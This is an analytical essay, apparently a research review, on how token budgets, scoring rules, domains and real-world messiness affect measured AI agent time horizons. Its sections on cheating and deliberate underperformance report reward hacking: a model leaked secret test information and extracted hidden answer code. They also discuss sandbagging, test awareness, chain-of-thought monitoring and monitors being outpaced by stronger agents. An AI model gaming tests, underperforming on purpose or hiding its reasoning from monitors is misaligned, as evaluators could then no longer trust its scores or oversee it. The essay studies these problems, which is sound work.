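The token budget can matter much more than the scaffold. In AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours on cybersecurity tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The token budget affects the trend because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own, and found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which only the newest models could have solved.

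Suppose a token budget is ample for one-hour tasks but too small for most tasks over four hours. An older model has a one-hour horizon, and extra tokens would not help it. A model released a year later could reach 16 hours with enough tokens, but reaches only four on this budget. The evaluator therefore measures a doubling time of six months, when it would be three months with enough tokens.

In the earlier safety example, a developer with an agent at 10 hours expected to have 16 months before agents reached 160 hours. AISI's results could shorten that to about three months. If the developer had measured the 10-hour horizon on a budget as tight as AISI's smaller one, a sevenfold correction would put the agent at 70 hours, and a trend 60% steeper would cut the doubling time from 4 months to 2.5.

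AISI calculates the horizon at a smaller token budget by counting any run that had not succeeded within that budget as a failure. This may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because an agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have used them more sparingly.

METR's own horizons are probably much less affected, because its token budgets are larger. In the scaffold study, it gave 8 million tokens to Opus 4.5 and 16 million to GPT-5. When it raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million, the horizon barely changed.

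*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also found that extra tokens add little on software tasks once the budget is large. The study tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, raising the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points to the success rate. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added nearly 12 points. The two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets on these problems, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

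A token budget that was large enough for Opus 4.5 may be too small for its successors. If 8 million tokens are just enough for five-hour tasks, AISI's relationship implies that 40-hour tasks need about 34 to 64 million. AISI also reports that no model with a budget of less than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. METR therefore has to keep raising its budgets as horizons grow, or the measured trend will flatten even if progress does not slow.

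*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this simulation and another attack, and found no token budget at which performance levelled off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. An attacker with enough money could do the same, so a safety case that argues a model is incapable of an attack needs to test it with a budget the attacker could afford.

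However, evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep budgets small. AISI explains that without its 2.5-million-token cap, models would solve too many of its cyber tasks for it to calculate a horizon. The cap lets AISI compare models on these tasks, but the resulting horizons are too short to serve as upper limits.

### Attempts within a run

An evaluator also has to decide whether an agent can submit again after a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. The extra submissions raised success on SWE-Bench Pro by about 14 points over the first submission alone, far more than the extra tokens did.

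The gain from extra submissions also depends on whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, extra submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. An attacker trying to break into a computer often gets such feedback, because they can see whether the break-in worked. A test that allows only one submission can therefore understate this danger. The trend is also distorted if newer models are better at using extra submissions, or if the evaluator changes the submission rules between models.

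### Cheating

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR counts it as cheating when an agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before METR settles the scores.

In June 2026, cheating made one model's horizon almost impossible to determine. METR (2026) detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with ReAct. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

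| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. To see why the scoring rule matters so much, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at ten-hour tasks, of which it solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its horizon is therefore shorter than ten hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

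Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the work within the rules. This suits someone who wants to use the agent, but it can underestimate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

Excluding the runs in which the agent cheated is an attempt to measure what it can do honestly. This works only if, without cheating, the agent would have done about as well on those runs as on the remaining ones of similar length. That is doubtful, since an agent has more reason to cheat when the honest solution is difficult. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about its horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

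Counting cheating as success measures an agent's ability to get a passing score by any means, but the human times measure how long people take to do the task properly. If a person needs 20 hours to write a program and an agent finds the answer in a file that the person could have opened in 20 minutes, the agent has not shown that it can do a 20-hour task. Finding a hidden answer can still take skill, which an evaluator worried about computer break-ins should care about.

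METR considered none of the three figures robust, because they depend heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it treated those attempts. The highest figure is also far above the range in which TH1.1 gives reliable measurements. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the judgment relies partly on the trend, METR cannot then use the model as independent evidence for it.

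The rule for scoring cheating changes the trend in time horizons as well as their level, because some models cheat much more than others. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If METR counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, which suggests no progress by late June. If METR drops the cheating runs, its horizon is 71 hours, which suggests a doubling time of less than two months.

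Reward-hacking rates also vary widely in newer tests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, the startup Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. These scenarios differ from METR's tasks, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. But if OpenAI has made its models cheat less since GPT-5.6 Sol, their horizons will rise under METR's standard rule even if their underlying ability stays the same. Cheating that METR misses counts as success and makes the horizon too long. If models became better at hiding it, the measured trend would be too fast.

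### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also perform below its ability, for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. The measured horizon would then be too short, and the success curve might not reveal this, because a model that deliberately fails only long tasks produces the same pattern of results as a weaker model.

To do this selectively, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they know it. It warns that capable models might also hold back on tests of ability. During its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the model underperformed on purpose.

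Evaluators look for underperformance partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review this reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review helped establish that strategic underperformance was unlikely and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

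This approach works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. METR was therefore glad that OpenAI had avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, since penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide it. METR could also become more concerned if a future model visibly misbehaved much less, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

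METR has also tested monitors by giving agents a second task alongside an HCAST task and having another model try to detect it. Detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor, so a monitor that works today may miss what a stronger agent does later. METR is considering highly realistic simulations for testing how models behave, but does not know whether they are feasible. It is also exploring probes, which examine a model's internal computations for signs of reasoning about being tested.

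If every model held back by the same proportion, underperformance would lower the measured horizons without changing their growth rate. It more likely distorts the growth rate too, because older models were probably less able to recognise a test and choose which tasks to fail. The measured horizon would then fall further behind the real one with each generation. In the earlier example, a model that showed a 10-hour horizon but could reach 40 hours would leave the developer with eight months instead of 16. A larger budget or a better scaffold might not reveal the difference.

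## Whether the trend is the same in other domains

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, but the dangers forecasters worry about also involve other skills, such as breaking into networks or opening accounts online. Applying METR's trend to those dangers assumes that both the horizon and its doubling time are the same as in software. In most of the other domains researchers have measured, the doubling time is within about a factor of two of METR's, but the horizons differ by up to a hundredfold.

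### METR's survey of existing benchmarks

The first systematic comparison was METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR used nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some information about how long the tasks take people. They include science questions (GPQA Diamond), mathematics contests (MATH and AIME), programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and work on a desktop or in a browser (OSWorld and WebArena). METR also estimated a horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, counting an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task.

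Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, and a single number can't determine both a horizon and a slope. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. METR's 0.6 counts task length in doublings, so each doubling divides the odds of success by about 1.8. (With natural logarithms, the same slope is about 0.87.)

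If the assumed slope is wrong, the doubling time will be wrong too. Consider a benchmark with equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks, on which the best score rises from 60% to 90% in a year:

| | METR's assumed slope | A slope twice as steep |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at a score of 60% | 36 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Horizon at a score of 90% | 6.4 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 5.4 months |

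METR found that assuming a slope for how success falls with task length made progress on LiveCodeBench look too fast, because success falls much more steeply there than on METR's own tasks. It therefore estimated the real slope from the scores for easy, medium and hard problems. On METR's own suite, estimates that used the assumed slope were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

The human times are rougher than METR's usual ones. Kwa took the MATH times from his own attempts at 28 problems, and the LiveCodeBench times from his practice for job interviews.

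METR also excluded benchmarks on which task length hardly predicts success. It dropped a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length changed the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28. Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, shows why such a rule is necessary. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that gradual decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because questions about long videos are not much harder than those about short ones.

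On the science, mathematics and programming benchmarks, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months. METR's suite was in the middle of this group. Horizons for desktop and browser work were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years of growth at four months per doubling.

The doubling times ranged from about 3 months on AIME problems to about 20 months for Tesla's software. Four doublings would take one year at the first rate and almost seven at the second. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its selection of benchmarks may favour domains with fast progress. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and METR thinks researchers may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. The survey also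 had very few domains with short horizons, so it provides little evidence about whether AI will catch up in the areas where it is weakest.

*BRIDGE* (2026) addresses the shortage of data on how long tasks take humans by estimating those times from how well models perform. It finds horizons of about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%, doubling every six to seven months. This method makes more benchmarks usable, but it can't test whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI, because it relies on that relationship to estimate the times.

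### Offensive cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the most closely studied domain outside general software. AISI has a suite of narrow tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, and reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

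In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The February estimate did not depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If an agent were four doublings away from a dangerous ability, three months of new evidence and analysis would have cut the forecast time to reach it from 32 months to under 19.

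Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then scored well above both trends. AISI reported in May 2026 that it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Because Mythos Preview has reached the suite's ceiling, AISI can't tell how far above the trend it is.

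AISI's human times also differ from METR's. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The six longest tasks had only a few timed attempts. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task shortens the horizons and probably makes their growth look slower. For these reasons, AISI's 16-minute horizon for Sonnet 4.5 can't be compared directly with METR's 50% horizon of about two hours for the same model.

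AISI's results also show that a model's ability can rise without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A trend line that plots each model at a single release date can easily miss a gain like this. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the agent started with access to them.

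Two studies outside government used METR's method on offensive cybersecurity tasks. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) tested models from the previous five years on five benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and that horizon doubled about every five months. A later note, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), listed the weaknesses of this work. Each model had one attempt per task, and the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates. All the longer tasks came from hacking competitions, which cover only a small part of real attacks.

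Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks and time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the doubling time was 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

The doubling times in the two studies agree, but the horizons are not consistent with a single trend. Going from 6 minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026 would take five doublings in eight months, or one every 1.6 months. At Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon would have grown to only about 16 minutes. Most of the remaining twelvefold difference probably comes from changes in the tasks, human times and test set-up. Each study can still give a reasonable doubling time, but joining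 them into one series would give a doubling time that is far too short.

The token budget also affects measured horizons in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. That increase equals ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus found. The larger budget brings the model's horizon close to the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 on software tasks, so much of the apparent gap between the two domains may come from the budget.

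Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind the best closed models. Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months for GLM-5. AISI found that GLM-5's successor, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. A developer's restrictions on its own model may therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by less than half a year.

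### Where human time predicts less

On the original OSWorld benchmark, half the tasks took people no more than about two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails change what it has to do. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

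Agents still did worse on the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and none that take over 163 minutes. Agents also took more steps on tasks that take people longer. But of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy, judged by the agents' average partial scores.

Perception and timing explain part of this. A person can close a moving pop-up window without thinking. An agent working from screenshots sees the close button, decides to click it, and misses because the window has moved. The task is short for a person, but an agent can fail it even if it handles long sequences of steps well.

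No tested model completed half the tasks even in the shortest group, so *OSWorld 2.0* gives no direct 50% horizon. METR's average slope still allows a crude estimate. A 22% success rate on half-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 7 minutes, and an 80% rate on the original OSWorld's two-minute tasks implies about 10 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite is 70 to 100 times longer. METR's survey found a gap of 40 to 100 times in early 2025, but this estimate is too rough to show whether desktop work has since kept pace with software or fallen further behind.

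Task length predicts AI success even less well in a study of ordinary office work that Clark summarises. Researchers at MIT collected 17,000 evaluations from workers of how well AI performed 3,000 text-based tasks from their jobs. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of tasks that the best models completed successfully half the time rose from three or four hours to a week. If a week means 40 working hours, that length doubled about every 4.3 months, the same rate as on METR's suite.

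The agreement is misleading, because success hardly depends on task length in these data. By late 2025, models succeeded on 70% of one-hour tasks and 50% of week-long ones. Each doubling of length cut the odds of success by a factor of only about 1.17, which is too little to pass METR's exclusion rule. When length matters this little, the horizon grows elevenfold if success on three-and-a-half-hour tasks rises only from 50% to about 64%. The doubling time also depends heavily on the success threshold. At 70%, the horizon rose from one minute to one hour, doubling every 2.5 months.

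The trend is smoother on Project Euler's puzzles. Holmes and Schmitt found that the longest horizon rose from about 5 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later. Fitting a line to the seven models that set a new record gives a doubling time of 75 days.

The human times for the puzzles are less certain. They run from when the website publishes a problem to when a user first answers it correctly, so they include any delay before the person starts. Holmes and Schmitt therefore used only the five fastest people on each problem. Using the fastest 50 would raise GPT-5.4's horizon from 4.3 to 107 hours and Opus 4.6's from 3.4 to 37.5 hours. GPT-5.4's horizon would then be almost 3 times as long as Opus 4.6's, rather than about 1.27 times, so the choice of people can change the trend as well as the individual horizons.

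Holmes and Schmitt stress that even where the curve fits well, it does not explain how models solve the problems or why they fail. A long software task may contain many steps that can each go wrong, whereas a Project Euler problem usually depends on one mathematical idea that may take a person four hours to find. The same horizon can therefore reflect different abilities, and a four-hour horizon on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can carry out a four-hour attack.

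### Whether software can stand in for the dangerous domains

The table compares the main results. The figure for office tasks comes from the calculation above. The horizons are for the best models unless the table lists another model.

| Domain | Success threshold | Horizon | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research (METR's TH1.1) | 50% | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 4.3 months | Since 2023 |
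| Science, mathematics and programming (METR) | 50% | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | To mid-2025 |
| Desktop and browser work (METR) | 50% | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | To March 2025 |
| Tesla's self-driving software (METR) | 50% | Not comparable | 20 months | To mid-2025 |
| Offensive cybersecurity (AISI) | 80% | 16 minutes (Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months | Late 2024 to February 2026 |
| Offensive cybersecurity (Peters) | 50% | 6 minutes | 5 months | 2020 to mid-2025 |
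| Offensive cybersecurity (Lyptus, in Clark) | 50% | 3.2 hours (Opus 4.6) | 5.7 months | Since 2024 |
| Office tasks (MIT, in Clark) | 50% | About a week | 4.3 months | Mid-2024 to late 2025 |
| Mathematical puzzles (Holmes and Schmitt) | 50% | 4.3 hours (GPT-5.4) | 2.5 months | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Long desktop tasks (*OSWORLD 2.0*) | 50% | Below the tested range | Not measured | June 2026 |

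For an agent that acts through computers, slow progress in driving hardly matters, but cybersecurity matters directly, as do the skills it would need to copy itself to other machines and keep running there. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has also seen fast gains in self-replication capabilities.

For cyberattacks, the software trend is a reasonable first guess at the doubling time but a poor guide to sudden jumps. AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's 80% horizons shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, but the same model was far above the trend on AISI's own cyber tasks. A developer who watched only the software chart would have missed much of the increase in the more dangerous ability. The length of the horizon also needs to be measured on cyber tasks.

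Some dangers do not depend on an agent's time horizon. Transformer also reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using the internet alone. In such cases a person does the laboratory work, so a model can increase the danger without being able to finish a long task by itself.

A dangerous plan may also combine several domains. Suppose an agent must complete a 160-hour network attack and a two-hour job on websites built for people, such as opening accounts and arranging payment. Its horizon starts at 10 hours for the attack and 10 minutes for the web work. If both horizons double every four months, the agent reaches the length needed for the attack in 16 months and for the web work in about 14. If the web horizon doubles only every eight months, the web work becomes the bottleneck because it takes almost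 29 months.

That bottleneck protects people only if the agent can't get around it. A human accomplice could open the accounts, or the agent could use a service that accepts commands from a program. In about a third of the tasks that *OSWorld 2.0* examined for unsafe behaviour, agents bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading a web application's internal data through the browser. To count on the extra 13 months, a developer would have to show that every practical route to the harm includes the work that agents do badly.

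## From benchmark tasks to real work

Even within software engineering, an agent that passes a benchmark task may be unable to do the job the task imitates. Working programmers have to find out what a client wants, fit new code into a larger project and satisfy colleagues. If agents' time horizons on such work are shorter by a constant factor, the benchmark overstates the horizons but not their growth rate. If the gap widens with each generation of models, the benchmark trend also overstates how fast real autonomy is growing.

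### How suite tasks differ from jobs

A program scores every task in METR's original suite, so answers need a fixed format and tasks can't depend much on value judgments. Agents also never have to coordinate or compete with anyone, and their surroundings rarely change unless the agents change them.

Automatic scoring could also make the trend look faster than it is, since developers train their newest models heavily on tasks that a program can grade. Kwa, writing for METR, thinks it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate ability at real work, because they would have to be more realistic than the tasks AI companies train on.

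The absence of other people from benchmark tasks matters more as horizons get longer, since most jobs that take months involve collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. Kwa says there is no right answer as to which, because METR has no tasks in which the agent and a person go back and forth. Lee adds that people at work don't always know what needs doing, change their goals along the way, and may disagree about whether the result is good.

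Mistakes also do more harm outside a test. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks, gives agents emails, calendars and receipts, as well as outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, about 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. A test that checked only the result would count those attempts as successes.

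On some real jobs, the time a human needs may not predict whether a model succeeds. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the website Upwork. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but Kwa reports that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and he doesn't know why.

### The 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tested whether realism changes the results by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, whether it involves a limited resource, and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. On this evidence, time horizons measured on cleaner tasks overstate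 what agents can do on messier work at a given date, but not how fast they are improving.

Witkin draws a different conclusion from the same analysis. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result. That is a good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. But it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from messiness, because success rates also depend on task length. A model with a one-hour horizon would do badly on four-hour tasks even if they were tidy.

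The parallel trends are also weaker evidence than they look because a program scores even the messiest tasks in the suite, and none of them involve other people. The comparison therefore can't show how the trend would change on tasks that lack automatic scoring or require working with others. It also covers only models up to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks an AI system would have to do to replace a software engineer.

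They examined 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and the results suggest why messy work is harder. In 12 of its failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. Agents had become better at responding to errors, but they still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. For example, an agent can rerun tests as it fixes code, but it has no similar way to check whether a report is convincing.

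### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench checks an agent's code by running tests, but software maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Maintainers also reject some changes that people write, so the gap between passing tests and being accepted may not be entirely due to AI.

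A rejection rate of this size has a surprisingly large effect on the horizon. Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon according to the tests, its success curve has a slope of 1, and maintainers accept the same share of its passing work at every task length:

| Share of passing work that maintainers accept | Pass rate the agent needs for 50% accepted work | 50% horizon for accepted work |
|---|---|---|
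| 100% | 50% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 56% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 63% | 6 hours |
| 60% | 83% | 2 hours |
| 50% | 100% | None |

If the share of test-passing work that is accepted stays the same from one model to the next, the benchmark gets the level of useful ability wrong but its growth rate right. But if that share rises from 60% to 80% while the test-based horizon doubles to 20 hours, the horizon for accepted work rises from 2 hours to 12, much faster than the benchmark suggests. If models instead learn to pass tests without writing better code, useful ability grows more slowly than the benchmark suggests. We can't tell which is happening from a single acceptance rate of about half.

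The maintainers' standard is also wrong for assessing some dangers, because an attacker needs malicious code to work and has little reason to care whether it follows coding conventions.

### Tasks that require judgment

The evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 included tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

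Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that would be hard to automate, such as deciding what is worth measuring. They are good evidence that long horizons on checkable tasks don't carry over to all research, but much weaker evidence about the trend, because models could improve a lot before they produced a design that a researcher would use. For example, if METR had judged 20 independent designs and found none useful, the models' true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The result would also be more informative if compared with the share of human designs that the same researchers find useful.

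There is some reason to expect slower progress on such work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Its report *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR estimates that AI development at Anthropic has become about twice as fast, but this estimate also rests on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

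### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how agents perform on the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI published its first detailed figures in September 2026, covering January to July. A November update extended the series to October and changed the methods. It gives the estimated share of tasks that agents complete on their own, with tasks grouped by how long OpenAI estimates a person would need.

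Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the company data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own data to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

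Naam compares these horizons with an extrapolation of METR's chart. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam's extrapolation gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than its horizon on real work, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times longer. The benchmark horizons are therefore about five doublings longer than the real-work horizons.

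Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. This is 15 times the OpenAI figure, so the gap without the index is still large, but less than half Naam's headline number.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, a claim that matters more for forecasts than the gap's size. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in either the extrapolated METR chart or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly.

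### Whose hours, and how much help

Some of the gap probably comes from comparing different people's hours. METR's times come from newcomers, who can take many times as long as people who know the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, an agent of the same ability will have a much shorter horizon on OpenAI's scale. Naam accepts that this difference could be as large as tenfold, which would reduce his factor of 33 to about three.

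Success rates also depend on whether companies count tasks that agents finished with human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks with help, they would have succeeded on fewer than 30% without it. The November rates count only work that agents finished on their own.

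Which definition is right depends on the danger. An agent acting against its developer's wishes can't ask the developer for help, so its unaided success rate is the one that matters. A criminal using an agent can correct it whenever it gets stuck, so the unaided rate is too low for that danger.

The September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI points out. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the chart would show a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

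Time horizons at high success thresholds are especially sensitive to requests that no agent could fulfil. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours on possible tasks, with a slope of 1. Its 80% horizon on those tasks is 2.5 hours. If 10% of requests are impossible, the recorded 80% horizon falls to 75 minutes, and if 15% are impossible, it falls to about 38 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is therefore reasonable, but changing it by a few percentage points can double or halve his result.

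### Whether the gap is growing

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may choose differently as the agents improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, relays OpenAI's own warning about this. A different mix of tasks could change the overall success rate substantially even if the agents stayed the same. At the rates above, it would be 66% if three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring training runs and the rest were writing serving code, and 39% if the proportions were reversed.

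A trend measured from company records will understate the pace of AI progress if researchers hand over harder or vaguer work as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail. METR's fixed suite avoids both problems, which is its main advantage over company records.

OpenAI's published rates don't clearly show slow growth. From March to October, the success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and almost tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. The table converts those gains into doubling times. The fixed-slope rows use the average slope from METR's suite, and the other two rows use a separate curve for each month.

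| Calculation from OpenAI's rates | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours, fixed slope | 4.0 months |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours, fixed slope | 3.3 months |
| 50% horizon, separate curves | 5.1 months |
| 80% horizon, separate curves | Roughly 20 months |

With a fixed slope, agents improved on real research tasks about as fast as on METR's suite, where the doubling time since 2023 is 4.3 months. Growth is slow only at 80% success, and that result is the least reliable of these because the 80% horizon is far outside the range of task lengths in either group. Naam's estimate uses more of OpenAI's data than this analysis does, so he may be right that agents have gained little reliability on short tasks. But the claim that real autonomy overall is falling further behind the benchmark needs more evidence than the 80% trend.

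Benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), or ported a very large game. She estimates that such projects would take people many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. These tasks were all very well specified, so the agents could check their progress against a clear standard.

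The evidence therefore suggests a large error in the level of time horizons for ordinary research work, though part of that error only reflects whose working hours are used to measure task length. It doesn't establish a general error in the trend. A growing gap between benchmark results and real work is most plausible where the work needs judgment or high reliability, because training on checkable tasks helps least there, but nobody has yet measured such work on a fixed set of tasks over several generations of models.

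### What a developer can count on

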